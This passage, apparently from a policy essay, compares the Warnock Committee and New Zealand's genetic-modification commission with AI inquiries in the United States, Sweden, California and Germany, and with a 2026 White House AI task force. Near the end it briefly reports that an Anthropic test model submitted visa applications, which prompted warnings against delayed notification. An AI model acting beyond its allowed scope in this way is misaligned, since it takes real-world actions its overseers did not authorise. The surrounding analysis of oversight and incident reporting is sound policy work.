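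In the same year, the Medical Research Council, which funds much of British medical research, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority. It inspected clinics, approved research projects and applied the 14-day limit, though it had no legal powers. Clinics and laboratories cooperated, partly because they depended on the two founding bodies for money or professional standing and partly because they feared a ban. The authority later renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority to hint to ministers that its work should be temporary.

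The government's white paper of November 1987 offered Parliament two alternative draft clauses on the central question of embryo research, one banning it and the other allowing it under licence up to 14 days after fertilisation. It served a very different purpose from Britain's white paper on AI, because ministers set out the options and left the moral decision to a free vote, in which MPs do not have to follow their party.

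In April 1990 the Commons voted for embryo research by 364 to 193. A few days earlier, doctors at Hammersmith Hospital in London had reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid inherited disease. The Warnock Committee had thought such testing was unlikely to be feasible for "some considerable time". Its forecast was wrong within six years, but its proposals covered the new technique unchanged, because they limited the age of the embryo and required a licence for whatever scientists did to it.

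The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law on 1 November 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began licensing in August 1991. *Ethics, embryos and evidence* (Hammond Browning, 2015) describes the Warnock report as the basis of the British legislation. Margaret Thatcher was prime minister from the committee's appointment to the passing of the Act, so no new government had to decide whether to adopt an earlier one's project.

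### The limit in 2026

Parliament has since changed much of the law around the 14-day limit. In 2001 it added work on serious diseases to the permitted purposes of research. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *Science and technology report opens debate on assisted reproduction laws*, a Commons committee then reviewed the whole Act and found that the regulator was struggling to keep up with technology, but that Warnock's foundations were "still sound". Parliament amended the Act in 2008 but kept the limit. In 2010 a new government planned to abolish the HFEA as part of an effort to reduce the number of public bodies, but it dropped the plan in 2013.

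The definition of an embryo has caused the harder problems. The committee took the meeting of egg and sperm as its starting point, and the Act did the same. But the scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 put the nucleus of an adult cell into an unfertilised egg. In November 2001 a High Court judge ruled that a human embryo made in this way would fall outside the Act. Parliament passed an emergency ban on reproductive cloning within three weeks, and higher courts later overturned the ruling.

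A similar question has now arisen about embryo models, which are embryo-like structures that scientists grow from stem cells. Britain has a code of practice for this work but no specific law, so it is unclear whether the legal limit on embryo research covers the models. An article in PoliticsHome warns that a minister or a court might suddenly classify them as embryos, and reports that a similar legal interpretation has effectively halted the research in Australia.

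There have also been calls to extend the 14-day limit. In 1984 and 1990 scientists could not keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for 14 days, so the rule did not restrict their work. Since 2016 it has been possible to keep embryos alive for longer, according to the law firm Bristows' *Human embryo research*. In 2024 the HFEA proposed a limit of 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024). Supporters hope that research in the extra two weeks would help explain miscarriage and congenital disorders. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that favours the change, cites surveys from 2017 and 2022 and a public dialogue in 2023 as signs that the public is open to it.

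In June 2026 the limit was still 14 days, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, was reviewing the ethical arguments for and against an extension. The dissenters of 1984 correctly predicted that scientists would ask for more time, but the limit has so far not been extended as they expected. Only Parliament can change it, although the regulator's support makes a change more likely than before.

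### "Everyone can count up to 14"

Critics on both sides call the 14-day limit on embryo research arbitrary. People who believe that an embryo has a right to life from fertilisation object to allowing any such research, and some scientists see no reason to stop at 14 days. The Warnock report conceded that no single stage of development is decisive, and another committee could have chosen 12 or 17 days on the same evidence.

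Warnock accepted part of this criticism. According to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026), she said that the committee had not chosen the number arbitrarily, but that the law needed a clear limit and "everyone can count up to 14". Anyone can also record the days and check them. A rule against research on embryos that had become "individuals" might have expressed the committee's reasoning better, but scientists, inspectors and courts would have disagreed about which embryos it covered.

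This argument seems to show that an exact limit can be worth having even if the neighbouring numbers are nearly as good. But 28 days is just as easy to count to as 14, so the choice between them has to rest on the moral status of the embryo and the value of the research.

The EU's AI Act also relies on a number, the computing threshold it uses to identify the riskiest general-purpose models. Developers can count calculations, and nobody thinks that a model just under the threshold is harmless. But a 14-day-old embryo is at the same stage of development now as in 1984, whereas developers keep getting more capable models out of the same amount of computing. A threshold for AI therefore needs regular revision, which Warnock's 14-day limit did not, and companies can use each revision to argue for a looser one.

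### A royal commission on genetic modification

New Zealand already had a law on genetically modified organisms when it set up its royal commission. Since the late 1990s, anyone who wanted to develop, test or release one had needed approval from the Environmental Risk Management Authority. Continuing public concern led to the commission, according to the McGuinness Institute's *The History of Genetic Modification* (2008). The Green Party, whose support the Labour-led government needed after the 1999 election, had campaigned for a royal commission.

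The government established the commission in May 2000. Scoop's *About the Royal Commission on Genetic Modification* lists just four members: Sir Thomas Eichelbaum, a former chief justice, who chaired it; Jacqueline Allan, a doctor; Jean Fleming, a biologist; and Richard Randerson, an Anglican bishop. As a royal commission, it could summon witnesses. While it sat, researchers and companies observed a voluntary moratorium on field trials and releases of modified organisms, so the commissioners did not have to study a changing situation.

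The commission consulted far more widely than Warnock's committee. The Royal Commission on Genetic Modification (2001) reported 15 public meetings, 28 workshops and 12 larger gatherings with Māori, a youth forum and more than 10,000 written submissions. It also held 13 weeks of formal hearings, where more than 100 organisations and individuals with a recognised interest presented their cases and nearly 300 witnesses, many from overseas, gave evidence.

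Most people who spoke at the public meetings or sent in submissions opposed any general release of modified organisms, especially in food. They worried about health, the environment and New Zealand's "clean green" image, but were more open to medical uses and to research in contained laboratories. The commissioners noted that these people had chosen to take part, and that supporters of the technology may have felt unwelcome at some of the meetings. They therefore commissioned an opinion survey, which found views more evenly balanced. They also stressed that the government had not asked them to hold a referendum.

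New Zealand's Royal Commission reported on 27 July 2001 with 49 recommendations under the theme of "preserving opportunities". It rejected both a country free of genetic modification and unrestricted use. It recommended that New Zealand keep its options open and proceed carefully, with conventional, organic and genetically modified farming side by side. The commissioners thought the existing regulator was sound but wanted to add a new type of approval called conditional release, which would require users of an organism to meet set conditions and report back.

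The commissioners also proposed three larger additions: a biotechnology strategy, a parliamentary commissioner to audit the technology, and a bioethics council called Toi te Taiao. The council would discuss cultural, ethical and spiritual questions, which they thought existing regulators were poorly equipped to handle. McGuinness, White and Versteeg (2008), in *Review of the Forty-Nine Recommendations*, treat the 49 recommendations as a package of safeguards accompanying the commission's openness to the technology. On that reading, a government that was open to the technology but didn't adopt the safeguards would not be following the commission's advice.

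Rogers-Hayden and Hindmarsh are more critical in *Modernity Contextualises New Zealand's Royal Commission on Genetic Modification*, stressing that the commission supported further development, including new field trials, despite strong public opposition. The commissioners were entitled to discount a self-selected majority, and Warnock's committee had also gone against much of the evidence it received. But the New Zealand commissioners had consulted people in every part of the country and needed to persuade many of them, which a report to ministers was unlikely to do.

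### From moratorium to stalled bill

The government replied within about three months. Its *Summary of key Government decisions* (2001) supported the overall strategy of preserving opportunities. Ministers allowed field trials to resume under tight controls, but Parliament replaced the voluntary moratorium on releases with a legal one that lasted until October 2003. Parliament then created the conditional release category. Ministers also produced a biotechnology strategy but never established the parliamentary commissioner.

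The Bioethics Council began work in December 2002. It held public discussions and published advice on using human genes in other organisms, on transplants from animals to people and on testing before birth. It could not approve or stop anything, and no statute protected it. The government that took office in late 2008 closed it in 2009. By contrast, New Zealand's Climate Change Commission, which was established by statute, was still telling ministers in 2026 that they had ignored its advice, according to CNA's *New Zealand blocks lawsuits against firms over climate harm*.

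New Zealand did not take up most of the opportunities that the commission wanted to preserve. RNZ's *Political parties negotiate controversial Gene Technology Bill, as progress stalls* (2026) describes the law as an effective 30-year ban on using gene technology outside the laboratory. In late 2024, a new government introduced a bill to end the ban. About 15,000 people made submissions, most of them against the bill, but a parliamentary committee recommended in October 2025 that it go ahead. Ministers had hoped to pass it by the end of 2025.

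The bill was still waiting for its second reading in May 2026, because the governing parties could not agree. ACT objected to a planned Māori advisory committee, and New Zealand First wanted stronger protection for health and the environment. The opposition Labour Party complained that the bill combined widely supported uses, such as medical research, with much riskier outdoor ones. The commission had found the same difference in public attitudes to medical and outdoor uses 25 years earlier.

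Parliament rose on 23 September with more than 60 bills unfinished (News Wire, *Parliament rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished*, 2026), and this was probably one of them. A new parliament can revive such bills, but the final count on 27 November gave the three governing parties 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority (WPXI, *Deadlocked final result in New Zealand's election leaves a new centrist party*). The reform's future therefore depends on coalition talks.

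### Why the British settlement lasted

| | Warnock Committee | Royal Commission on Genetic Modification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set up | July 1982 | May 2000 |
| Reported | June 1984 (23 months later) | July 2001 (14 months later) |
| Power to compel evidence | No | Yes |
| Government's plan in reply | November 1987 | October 2001 |
| Main legislation | 1990 | 2002 and 2003 |
| New body it led to | HFEA, 1991 to the present | Bioethics Council, 2002 to 2009 |
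| Position in 2026 | 14-day limit in force, with pressure to extend it | Reform bill not passed by May, prospects uncertain |

New Zealand's commission was quicker than the Warnock Committee at every stage, had stronger legal powers and heard from many more people, but its advice had less lasting effect.

One reason is that Warnock's committee gave Parliament a rule it could write into law. The New Zealand commission's advice to "preserve opportunities and proceed with caution" was reasonable, but a regulator could not use it to decide which crops to approve. People who wanted more genetic modification and people who wanted less could both quote part of it in support.

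The new bodies also had very different powers. Clinics need a licence from the HFEA, so a government that abolished it would have had to give the work to another body, and ministers found in 2013 that it was easier to keep it. The Bioethics Council had no power to license or approve anything. The same explanation fits New Zealand's approvals regulator, which the government merged into a larger agency in 2011 while the approvals continued.

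The timing of public consent probably mattered most. New Zealand consulted the public before the commission reached its conclusions, which then disappointed most participants. In Britain most of the public argument came after the report, when people had a definite proposal to attack or defend. MPs who had backed Powell's ban in 1985 had five years to see the voluntary authority at work and to hear from scientists and patients. They then voted as individuals to allow research, so the losing side could hardly claim that a committee had made the decision for them.

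The difference in subject may explain the outcomes as much as the design of the inquiries does. IVF produced children whose parents were glad to speak up for it. The first genetically modified crops, as the Royal Commission on Genetic Modification admitted, had few obvious benefits for consumers, and farmers who exported food had a reputation to protect. A precise rule and a powerful ethics council might not have overcome these disadvantages.

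### Research at home and years to argue

Both countries could control the activity they were studying. British embryo research took place in a small number of clinics and laboratories that inspectors could visit. New Zealand controlled its own borders and required official approval for any release of a modified organism. In each case a voluntary arrangement kept the situation stable for a time, because nearly everyone whose cooperation was needed had agreed to it.

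An AI inquiry in Oslo, Wellington or London cannot pause research in the same way while it deliberates, because the leading developers would continue training their models abroad. A government can restrict how people use those models at home, but that would not stop the training.

Parliament also had plenty of time to regulate embryo research. Twelve years passed between the first IVF birth and the Act, and another 26 before anyone could readily have broken the 14-day limit. Parliament could therefore set the limit well ahead of the technology and let people get used to it. The Warnock Committee's 23 months would be a long time in AI. METR found that the length of software tasks AI could complete grew 180-fold in no more time than that.

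The Voluntary Licensing Authority may be the easiest part of the British approach to adapt, because it started work within a year of the report, before Parliament legislated. An AI version would need developers to submit their most capable models for approval before any law required it. British embryo researchers accepted voluntary licensing partly because Parliament had just come close to banning their work. AI companies would have less reason to agree unless governments where they operate could credibly threaten something similar.

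## Expert inquiries into AI: the United States, Sweden and California

The first large American inquiry into AI took two and a half years to deliver its final report. Sweden's AI Commission took just under one year, and a working group in California took less than nine months. All three were temporary panels, and none could force a company to hand over evidence. Some of the American commission's advice became law before its final report came out, because it had been sending recommendations to Congress as it worked. The Swedish commission finished seven months early and left much of the detailed work to others. California's group reported while a state senator was drafting a bill, so it is hard to tell how much of the resulting law came from the report.

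### An inquiry created by a defence bill

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the annual defence bill of August 2018, having closed its own advisory body on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. NSCAI's *The Final Report* states that the commission's mandate was to recommend how to advance AI to meet the country's security and defence needs. The commissioners therefore started from the premise that the United States needed more AI, and were not asked to consider whether it should go slower.

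Members of Congress, the defence secretary and the commerce secretary chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. The vice-chair, Robert Work, was a former deputy defence secretary. Safra Catz ran the software company Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, and two other members held senior posts at Microsoft and Google.

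The commissioners published an interim report in November 2019 and further recommendations during 2020. Where they could, they supplied draft legislation and executive orders to give politicians who agreed with them a starting point. Congress used several of their ideas in the defence act that became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the final report. The act made the Pentagon's AI centre answer to the deputy defence secretary and created a task force to plan shared computing facilities for AI researchers.

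The commission unanimously approved its final report and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The report's 16 chapters set out a strategy for beating China in AI. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* noted that the commissioners asked for $40 billion to expand AI research and called it a "modest down payment". Bliss (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence is Critical to National Security, Defense, U.S. Economy*, also highlights their plans for training an AI workforce and their guidance on using AI in war while upholding democratic values.

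In July 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which gave the chip industry about $52 billion. The commission had urged federal support for domestic chip factories, but chip makers had too, and shortages during the pandemic had already alarmed politicians of both parties. Congress might well have passed the act without the commission. The earlier changes to the Pentagon's AI centre are better evidence of the commission's influence, because far fewer people were lobbying for them. Congress did not take up the commission's proposal for a new academy to train technologists for government.

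### Industry members and closed meetings

Critics objected that several commissioners worked for companies that sold cloud computing to the government, or hoped to, while recommending that the government spend much more on AI. It became widely known only in 2022 that Schmidt had also invested in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission. His spokesperson replied that he had complied with the disclosure rules. Defenders of the commission could add that elected politicians and cabinet members had picked the members, and that few people outside the industry understood the technology as well as they did.

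These replies are somewhat persuasive, but they don't address the main complaint. A person can disclose every investment and still sincerely believe that what is good for the industry is good for the country. The unanimous vote is not very reassuring either, since nearly all the members came from technology, defence or government research. A panel with more sceptics might have split, as the Warnock Committee did, and Congress would have learned where the disagreements were.

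The commission also worked largely in private at first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued in September 2019 to obtain its records. Government lawyers argued that the freedom of information law did not apply to the commission, and later that the law on open advisory meetings did not either. A federal judge rejected the first argument in December 2019 and the second in June 2020. The commission then opened its full meetings to the public and streamed the session at which it approved the final report. Some secrecy was reasonable for a body that handled classified material, but the rulings suggest the commission had kept more from the public than the law allowed.

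### How much the commission anticipated

By the time the commission reported, OpenAI's GPT-3 was nine months old, and members from Google and Microsoft knew about large language models from their own companies' work. Yet none of the 16 chapters was about general-purpose models. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), published that January, began with chapters on emerging threats, warfare, autonomous weapons, intelligence and technical talent in government. The commissioners warned about AI-generated disinformation and AI-assisted cyberattacks, but they mostly treated AI as something the armed forces and intelligence agencies would buy and use, not something a private company might lose control of.

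Their advice on chips has held up better. They wanted the United States and its allies to restrict China's access to the machines that make advanced chips, and the American government introduced broad controls of this kind in October 2022. They did not need to predict which kind of AI would succeed, because every leading approach needed a lot of computing power.

The commission closed in October 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT appeared. Schmidt then founded a private organisation to continue its work, but Congress no longer had a commission that could revise the advice.

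In June 2023 two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives proposed a broader commission. US Congress' *National AI Commission Act* (2023) would have created a panel of 20, with each party appointing ten members. Members would have needed a background in computer science, civil society, industry or government. No single background could have supplied a majority, so technology executives could not have dominated the panel.

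The bill, which Congress never passed, was also designed to produce advice quickly and update it. The commission would have had six months from the appointment of its members to produce an interim report, including any urgent regulatory proposals, and six more to design a binding regulatory framework. A year later it would have published a follow-up report with corrections and then closed. Its access to evidence would have been weaker. Federal agencies would have had to provide information, but if anyone else refused, the commission could only have reported the refusal to Congress and the investigating authorities.

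### Sweden's commission reports early

Sweden's government appointed its AI Commission on 7 December 2023 and gave it until 1 July 2025. Carl-Henric Svanberg, a former chief executive of the telecoms company Ericsson, chaired it. The ten other members included professors, an information security specialist and a trade union leader. The commission then added seven "high-level experts", including the chief executives of Ericsson and the truck maker Volvo, and the heads of two government agencies.

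Sweden's AI Commission delivered its roadmap on 26 November 2024. AI-kommissionen (2025) explains that the members saw weak political leadership as one of Sweden's biggest problems in AI, and thought a lack of planning and coordination was slowing the country down. Taking another seven months to write the roadmap would have contradicted their warning to ministers that delay was dangerous. They also chose to write the basis of a national AI strategy, which the government could adopt as a whole.

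The commission's evidence that Sweden was falling behind included the country's drop from 15th in 2020 to 25th in 2024 in the Global AI Index, an international ranking. On government strategy, Sweden came 57th out of 83 countries. The commission blamed Sweden's decentralised administration, which leaves each agency and municipality to decide how far to use AI. Small municipalities often lack the money and skills, and many officials avoid the technology for fear of making a mistake.

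The roadmap's 75 proposals included centres of excellence and graduate schools for AI research, money for visiting researchers, and an "AI workshop" where public bodies could share tools and expertise. The commission also wanted to teach the general public about AI. It warned the government against choosing only some of the proposals, because they depended on each other. For example, computing power is of little use to a hospital without good data.

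Safety was a minor theme. The commission wanted Sweden to get the most benefit from AI at the least risk, but security was only one of ten parts of its proposed AI "ecosystem", alongside electricity, telecoms, data and venture capital. The supplementary report it published in February 2025 discusses job losses, privacy, biased algorithms and people who cannot use digital services, and warns of malicious use. But the danger it mentions most often is that Sweden will adopt AI too slowly.

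The commission's membership and some of its sources may have contributed to this emphasis. It cited an estimate that full use of generative AI could raise Sweden's annual output by about 9% within ten years, compared with 2% if adoption came late. Consultants working for Google produced the estimate. The commission disclosed this in a footnote, but an inquiry with a sceptical economist on its staff might have looked for a second estimate. However, the commission was answering the question ministers had asked, which was how to strengthen the development and use of AI in a sustainable and secure way.

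Because the commission finished early, it assessed the consequences of its proposals only afterwards, in the February supplement, although Swedish rules require inquiries to make such an assessment. The supplement gave just an overview, partly because many of the proposals needed further study before they could become bills. Delivering the broad plan seven months early helped with proposals that needed only money or an instruction to an agency. For proposals that needed legislation, other inquiries still had to do the slow work of drafting it.

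In 2025 the government asked the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency to build the AI workshop. Both agencies' directors-general had been among the commission's high-level experts. This makes the proposal easier to carry out, because the people responsible have already agreed to it, but it also means that the agencies helped to recommend their own new task. The government adopted only parts of the roadmap, as the commission had feared.

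Waiting until July 2025 would not have kept the roadmap's account of the technology up to date. OpenAI announced a model called o3 in December 2024, less than a month after the roadmap appeared. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that o3 scored 25% on a very hard mathematics test on which its predecessor, released months before, had scored 2%.

### A veto and a working group in California

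In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and pay for yearly outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued them if their models caused or threatened a catastrophe.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence, and announced the same day that a group of experts would help develop them.

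Three people led the working group: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and co-founded an AI start-up. Her appointment gave reason to suspect that the governor had picked advisers who agreed with him.

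The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, took comments for three weeks, and published its final report on 17 June. It said it was not arguing for or against any particular bill, but its recommendations went further than an opponent of regulation would have liked. It also said that the evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the March draft.

The group's main argument was that governments should require AI developers to publish information about their safety practices and tests. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and if they can choose what to disclose, the public may learn about a danger long after they do. The report gave the example of cigarette companies, which withheld their own research on the harms of smoking from the public for decades.

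Published information can still be wrong or selective, so the group adopted the slogan "trust but verify". It recommended independent testing, with legal protection for outside researchers who look for faults in good faith. It also wanted protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents, so the government could learn from events nobody had predicted. It advised against relying on computing power alone to decide which models the rules should cover.

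One weakness of the approach is that transparency does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The group answered that better information would let the state write stricter rules later if they proved necessary. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty as long as society can recover from the first serious accident. Anyone who fears an irreversible loss of control has reason to want some requirements before the evidence is complete.

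### How much of SB 53 came from the report

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, passed in September 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Newsom credited the working group, as did the legislature in the text of the law.

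| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Working group (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety plan | Required, with an edited version made public | Publish safety practices | Required and public |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits | Independent testing, with protection for researchers | No audits, but companies must describe their use of outside assessors |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Create a reporting system | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
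| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protect them | Protected |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | No recommendation | Not required |

SB 1047 already contained most of what the working group recommended and SB 53 enacted. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. In February, before the group's draft appeared, he added whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, both from his earlier bill, so these provisions can't have originated in the group's report.

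The strongest evidence of the group's influence is that Wiener amended SB 53 in July, about three weeks after the final report, to require published safety plans and incident reports. He presented the changes as a way to put the group's recommendations into law. He probably chose the parts of SB 1047 that the governor's own experts had since endorsed. Newsom could sign the new bill without admitting that he had been wrong to veto the old one.

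In New York, a rough comparison, the legislature passed a similar bill on frontier models on 12 June 2025, five days before the Californian group finished, so a state could get that far without an expert report of this kind. California would probably have had another bill in 2025 whatever the working group wrote. More likely, the report made transparency the bill's main purpose and helped secure the governor's signature. That is a substantial effect for nine months' work, but it depended on a legislator who had a text ready and a governor who had publicly promised to listen.

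The law did not follow all of the advice. An early version of the July text provided for independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. The law therefore applies the principle of "trust but verify" more fully to disclosure than to verification. Companies write their own safety plans, and officials have limited means of checking whether those plans are good.

| | US National Security Commission on AI | Sweden's AI Commission | California's working group |
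| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set up | August 2018 | December 2023 | September 2024 |
| Final report or roadmap | March 2021 (30 months) | November 2024 (just under 12 months) | June 2025 (under 9 months) |
| Who chose the leaders or members | Congress and two cabinet secretaries | The government | The governor |
| Power to compel companies | None | None | None |
| Clearest result | Clauses in the defence act of January 2021 | AI workshop for public bodies | Parts of SB 53, September 2025 |

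California's group was quick partly because it had a narrow question and relied mainly on published research. It did not try to find out what the companies knew about their unreleased models, and without legal powers it would have depended on their voluntary cooperation. The American commission covered subjects ranging from immigration to nuclear weapons, but its first legislative successes came roughly as quickly, counting from its interim report, because it released its advice in parts.

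### A permanent commission and a Manhattan Project

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission as a standing body in 2000. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members, who report every year on trade and security relations with China. Hastings-Woodhouse records that the first recommendation in the commission's November 2024 report was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. The Manhattan Project was the crash programme that built the atomic bomb.

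The commission gave little evidence that China was in such a race, and it did not explain how the government would decide that a system was too dangerous to build. Hastings-Woodhouse devotes her paper to such questions, without taking a position on whether a government project is a good idea. She would require the project's leaders to keep assessing how hard it is to control systems more intelligent than people, and to be ready to give up the race if they could not control such systems safely. She also wants a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to reject the training of a new model.

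By September 2025, the recommendation had made news but Congress had not acted on it, and AI development was still mostly in private hands with minimal oversight. The episode suggests that permanence alone will not make a body cautious or well informed about AI. The commission's job was to watch China, and its members saw AGI mainly as something China might get first. A permanent commission with a different remit could have started its study of the same technology with the risk of accidents.

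### 120 days at the White House

President Trump's administration has tried to move much faster. On 29 September 2026 he met the heads of leading AI companies, who signed a voluntary accord that he called "morally binding". He also suggested a committee of perhaps ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump announces AI committee, renames technology 'super intelligence'*. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

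The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, Semafor). That period therefore ends on 12 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The three vice-chairs head the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research and engineering arm.

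Officials run the task force, so it is not an expert inquiry in the usual sense. It has asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, will lead that study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The outside experts are therefore close to the people they are meant to advise, and a finding that the administration's policy was unsafe would be awkward for both groups.

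The final report to Trump must cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation, among other topics, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The charter also reportedly directs the task force to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

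For now, the government relies on warnings. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, the vice-chair from the Pentagon, is designing a system for companies to report such incidents. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate prosecutions and other cases involving AI (National Law Review, 2026, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

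Most recently, on 3 December, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments are more specific than any the NSCAI obtained from an AI company in three years, but they are voluntary, and the companies will choose the auditors.

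Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the task force had no durable strategy with authority from Congress. Her objection has more practical weight since the November elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Several incoming committee leaders have promised investigations, and unlike the task force they will be able to issue subpoenas. But they may not act together. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some of the future committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

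## Germany's study commissions: legislators and experts on one committee

Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, can set up a study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) in which politicians and experts study a subject together. The panels in the United States, Sweden and California, by contrast, advised politicians who had not taken part in the study. The Bundestag set up a study commission on the earth's atmosphere in 1987 and another on AI in 2018. The first has a reputation for bringing the parties together on climate change and shaping Germany's first emissions target. The AI commission took less time but had much less lasting influence.

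### Equal votes and a fixed end

The Bundestag added study commissions to its rules in 1969 to prepare decisions on broad and important subjects. It must set one up if a quarter of its members ask, so a large enough opposition can force a study that the government does not want. The experts on a commission can speak, propose text and vote just as the MPs can. The parties in parliament try to agree on the members and otherwise name them in proportion to their seats, and in practice each party brings its own experts. A commission has to report in time for a debate before the next election and ends with the parliamentary term.

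A study commission cannot compel anyone to testify or hand over documents, though a different kind of Bundestag committee, which investigates alleged wrongdoing, can. Ministers do not have to reply formally to a study commission's recommendations.

MPs who have spent two years on a study commission questioning researchers should understand the subject better than MPs who receive a summary. The experts also learn early which of their ideas no party will support.

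### Thirty-eight members and 800 pages

The Bundestag created the AI commission on 26 June 2018 with 19 MPs and 19 experts. It was due to report after the summer break of 2020, according to Computer & Automation's *Bundestag sets up commission on artificial intelligence*, and published its final report on 28 October 2020. The report was about 800 pages long and followed 94 meetings. Schröder and Röspel (2020), a trade unionist and a Social Democratic MP who both served on the commission, published a selection from it for union readers because hardly anyone could find their way through the full text.

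The members split into six project groups, on business, government, health, work and education, mobility, and the media. Aljoscha Burchardt, one of the experts, told FIfF, an association of computer scientists, that parliament's television channel broadcast the opening session. The project groups then did much of their work in private. According to the Bundestag's summary of the findings (2020), the public could see the experts' presentations to the full commission, interim summaries from each group and, from spring 2020, an online platform for discussion. The pandemic prevented the members from holding their planned focus groups.

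The commission believed that Germany could not stop the spread of AI and would gain nothing by trying. It wanted more money for research, better access to data, places where companies could test products under relaxed rules, and AI teaching from school onwards. Existing regulators would supervise AI in their own fields, much as in Britain's white paper. Employers would have to leave decisions about staff to people, and the government would work for a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The commission also proposed permanent monitoring of AI's economic effects, linked to a central body with the power to issue instructions.

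Schröder compared the report with 21 demands that his union, ver.di, had made about AI. By his count, the commission fully met 15, partly met four and rejected or ignored two. One of the two was protection for whistleblowers, which California has since written into law. In 2020, few people in Germany were considering what an employee might know about a dangerous model that no outsider had seen.

### Seventy-one dissents

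The report contains 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to them. Some disagreement helps parliament see where the difficulties are, but these dissents followed party lines. Eight MPs from the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), Chancellor Angela Merkel's party, objected to the chapter on data, and six experts signed with them. Two MPs from the Left Party and one expert objected to the chapter on business and work.

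That is to be expected when parties choose the experts. Being chosen this way makes them less independent than the members of the Warnock Committee, but readers can at least see whose side each expert took. The same bias is much harder to notice in a unanimous report like the American security commission's.

The CDU/CSU also objected to the advice on media markets, which included a digital tax on large platforms. Its dissents were a practical problem too, because the biggest party in government publicly opposed parts of the report on the day it came out.

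Members also disagreed about whether to sort AI systems into classes of risk in advance, as Germany's Data Ethics Commission had recommended. Such classes later became central to the EU's AI Act. The study commission did advise the government to press for common European rules and to limit obligations to high-risk uses.

### "Weak" AI and the arrival of ChatGPT

The commission considered human-level AI but set it aside. In passages that Schröder and Röspel reprint, it wrote that no existing system came close to human abilities, that scientists disagreed about how close one could ever come, and that human-level AI was very unlikely in the short or medium term. It therefore concentrated on "weak" AI, meaning systems that solve particular problems, if they were already in use or looked realistic within the next few years. It contrasted these with "strong" AI, which people now mostly call AGI,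 according to Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), a German network of AI specialists.

German MPs had encountered the idea before, in a written statement on strong AI and superintelligence submitted to a committee of the previous Bundestag.

OpenAI released ChatGPT 25 months after the commission's report, and more than a million people tried it within days, as the think tank cep noted. The commission had divided AI into weak and strong, but this next important development fell somewhere between the two. ChatGPT was not a tool for one particular problem, but it was also nowhere near human-level AI, so it did not refute the forecast.

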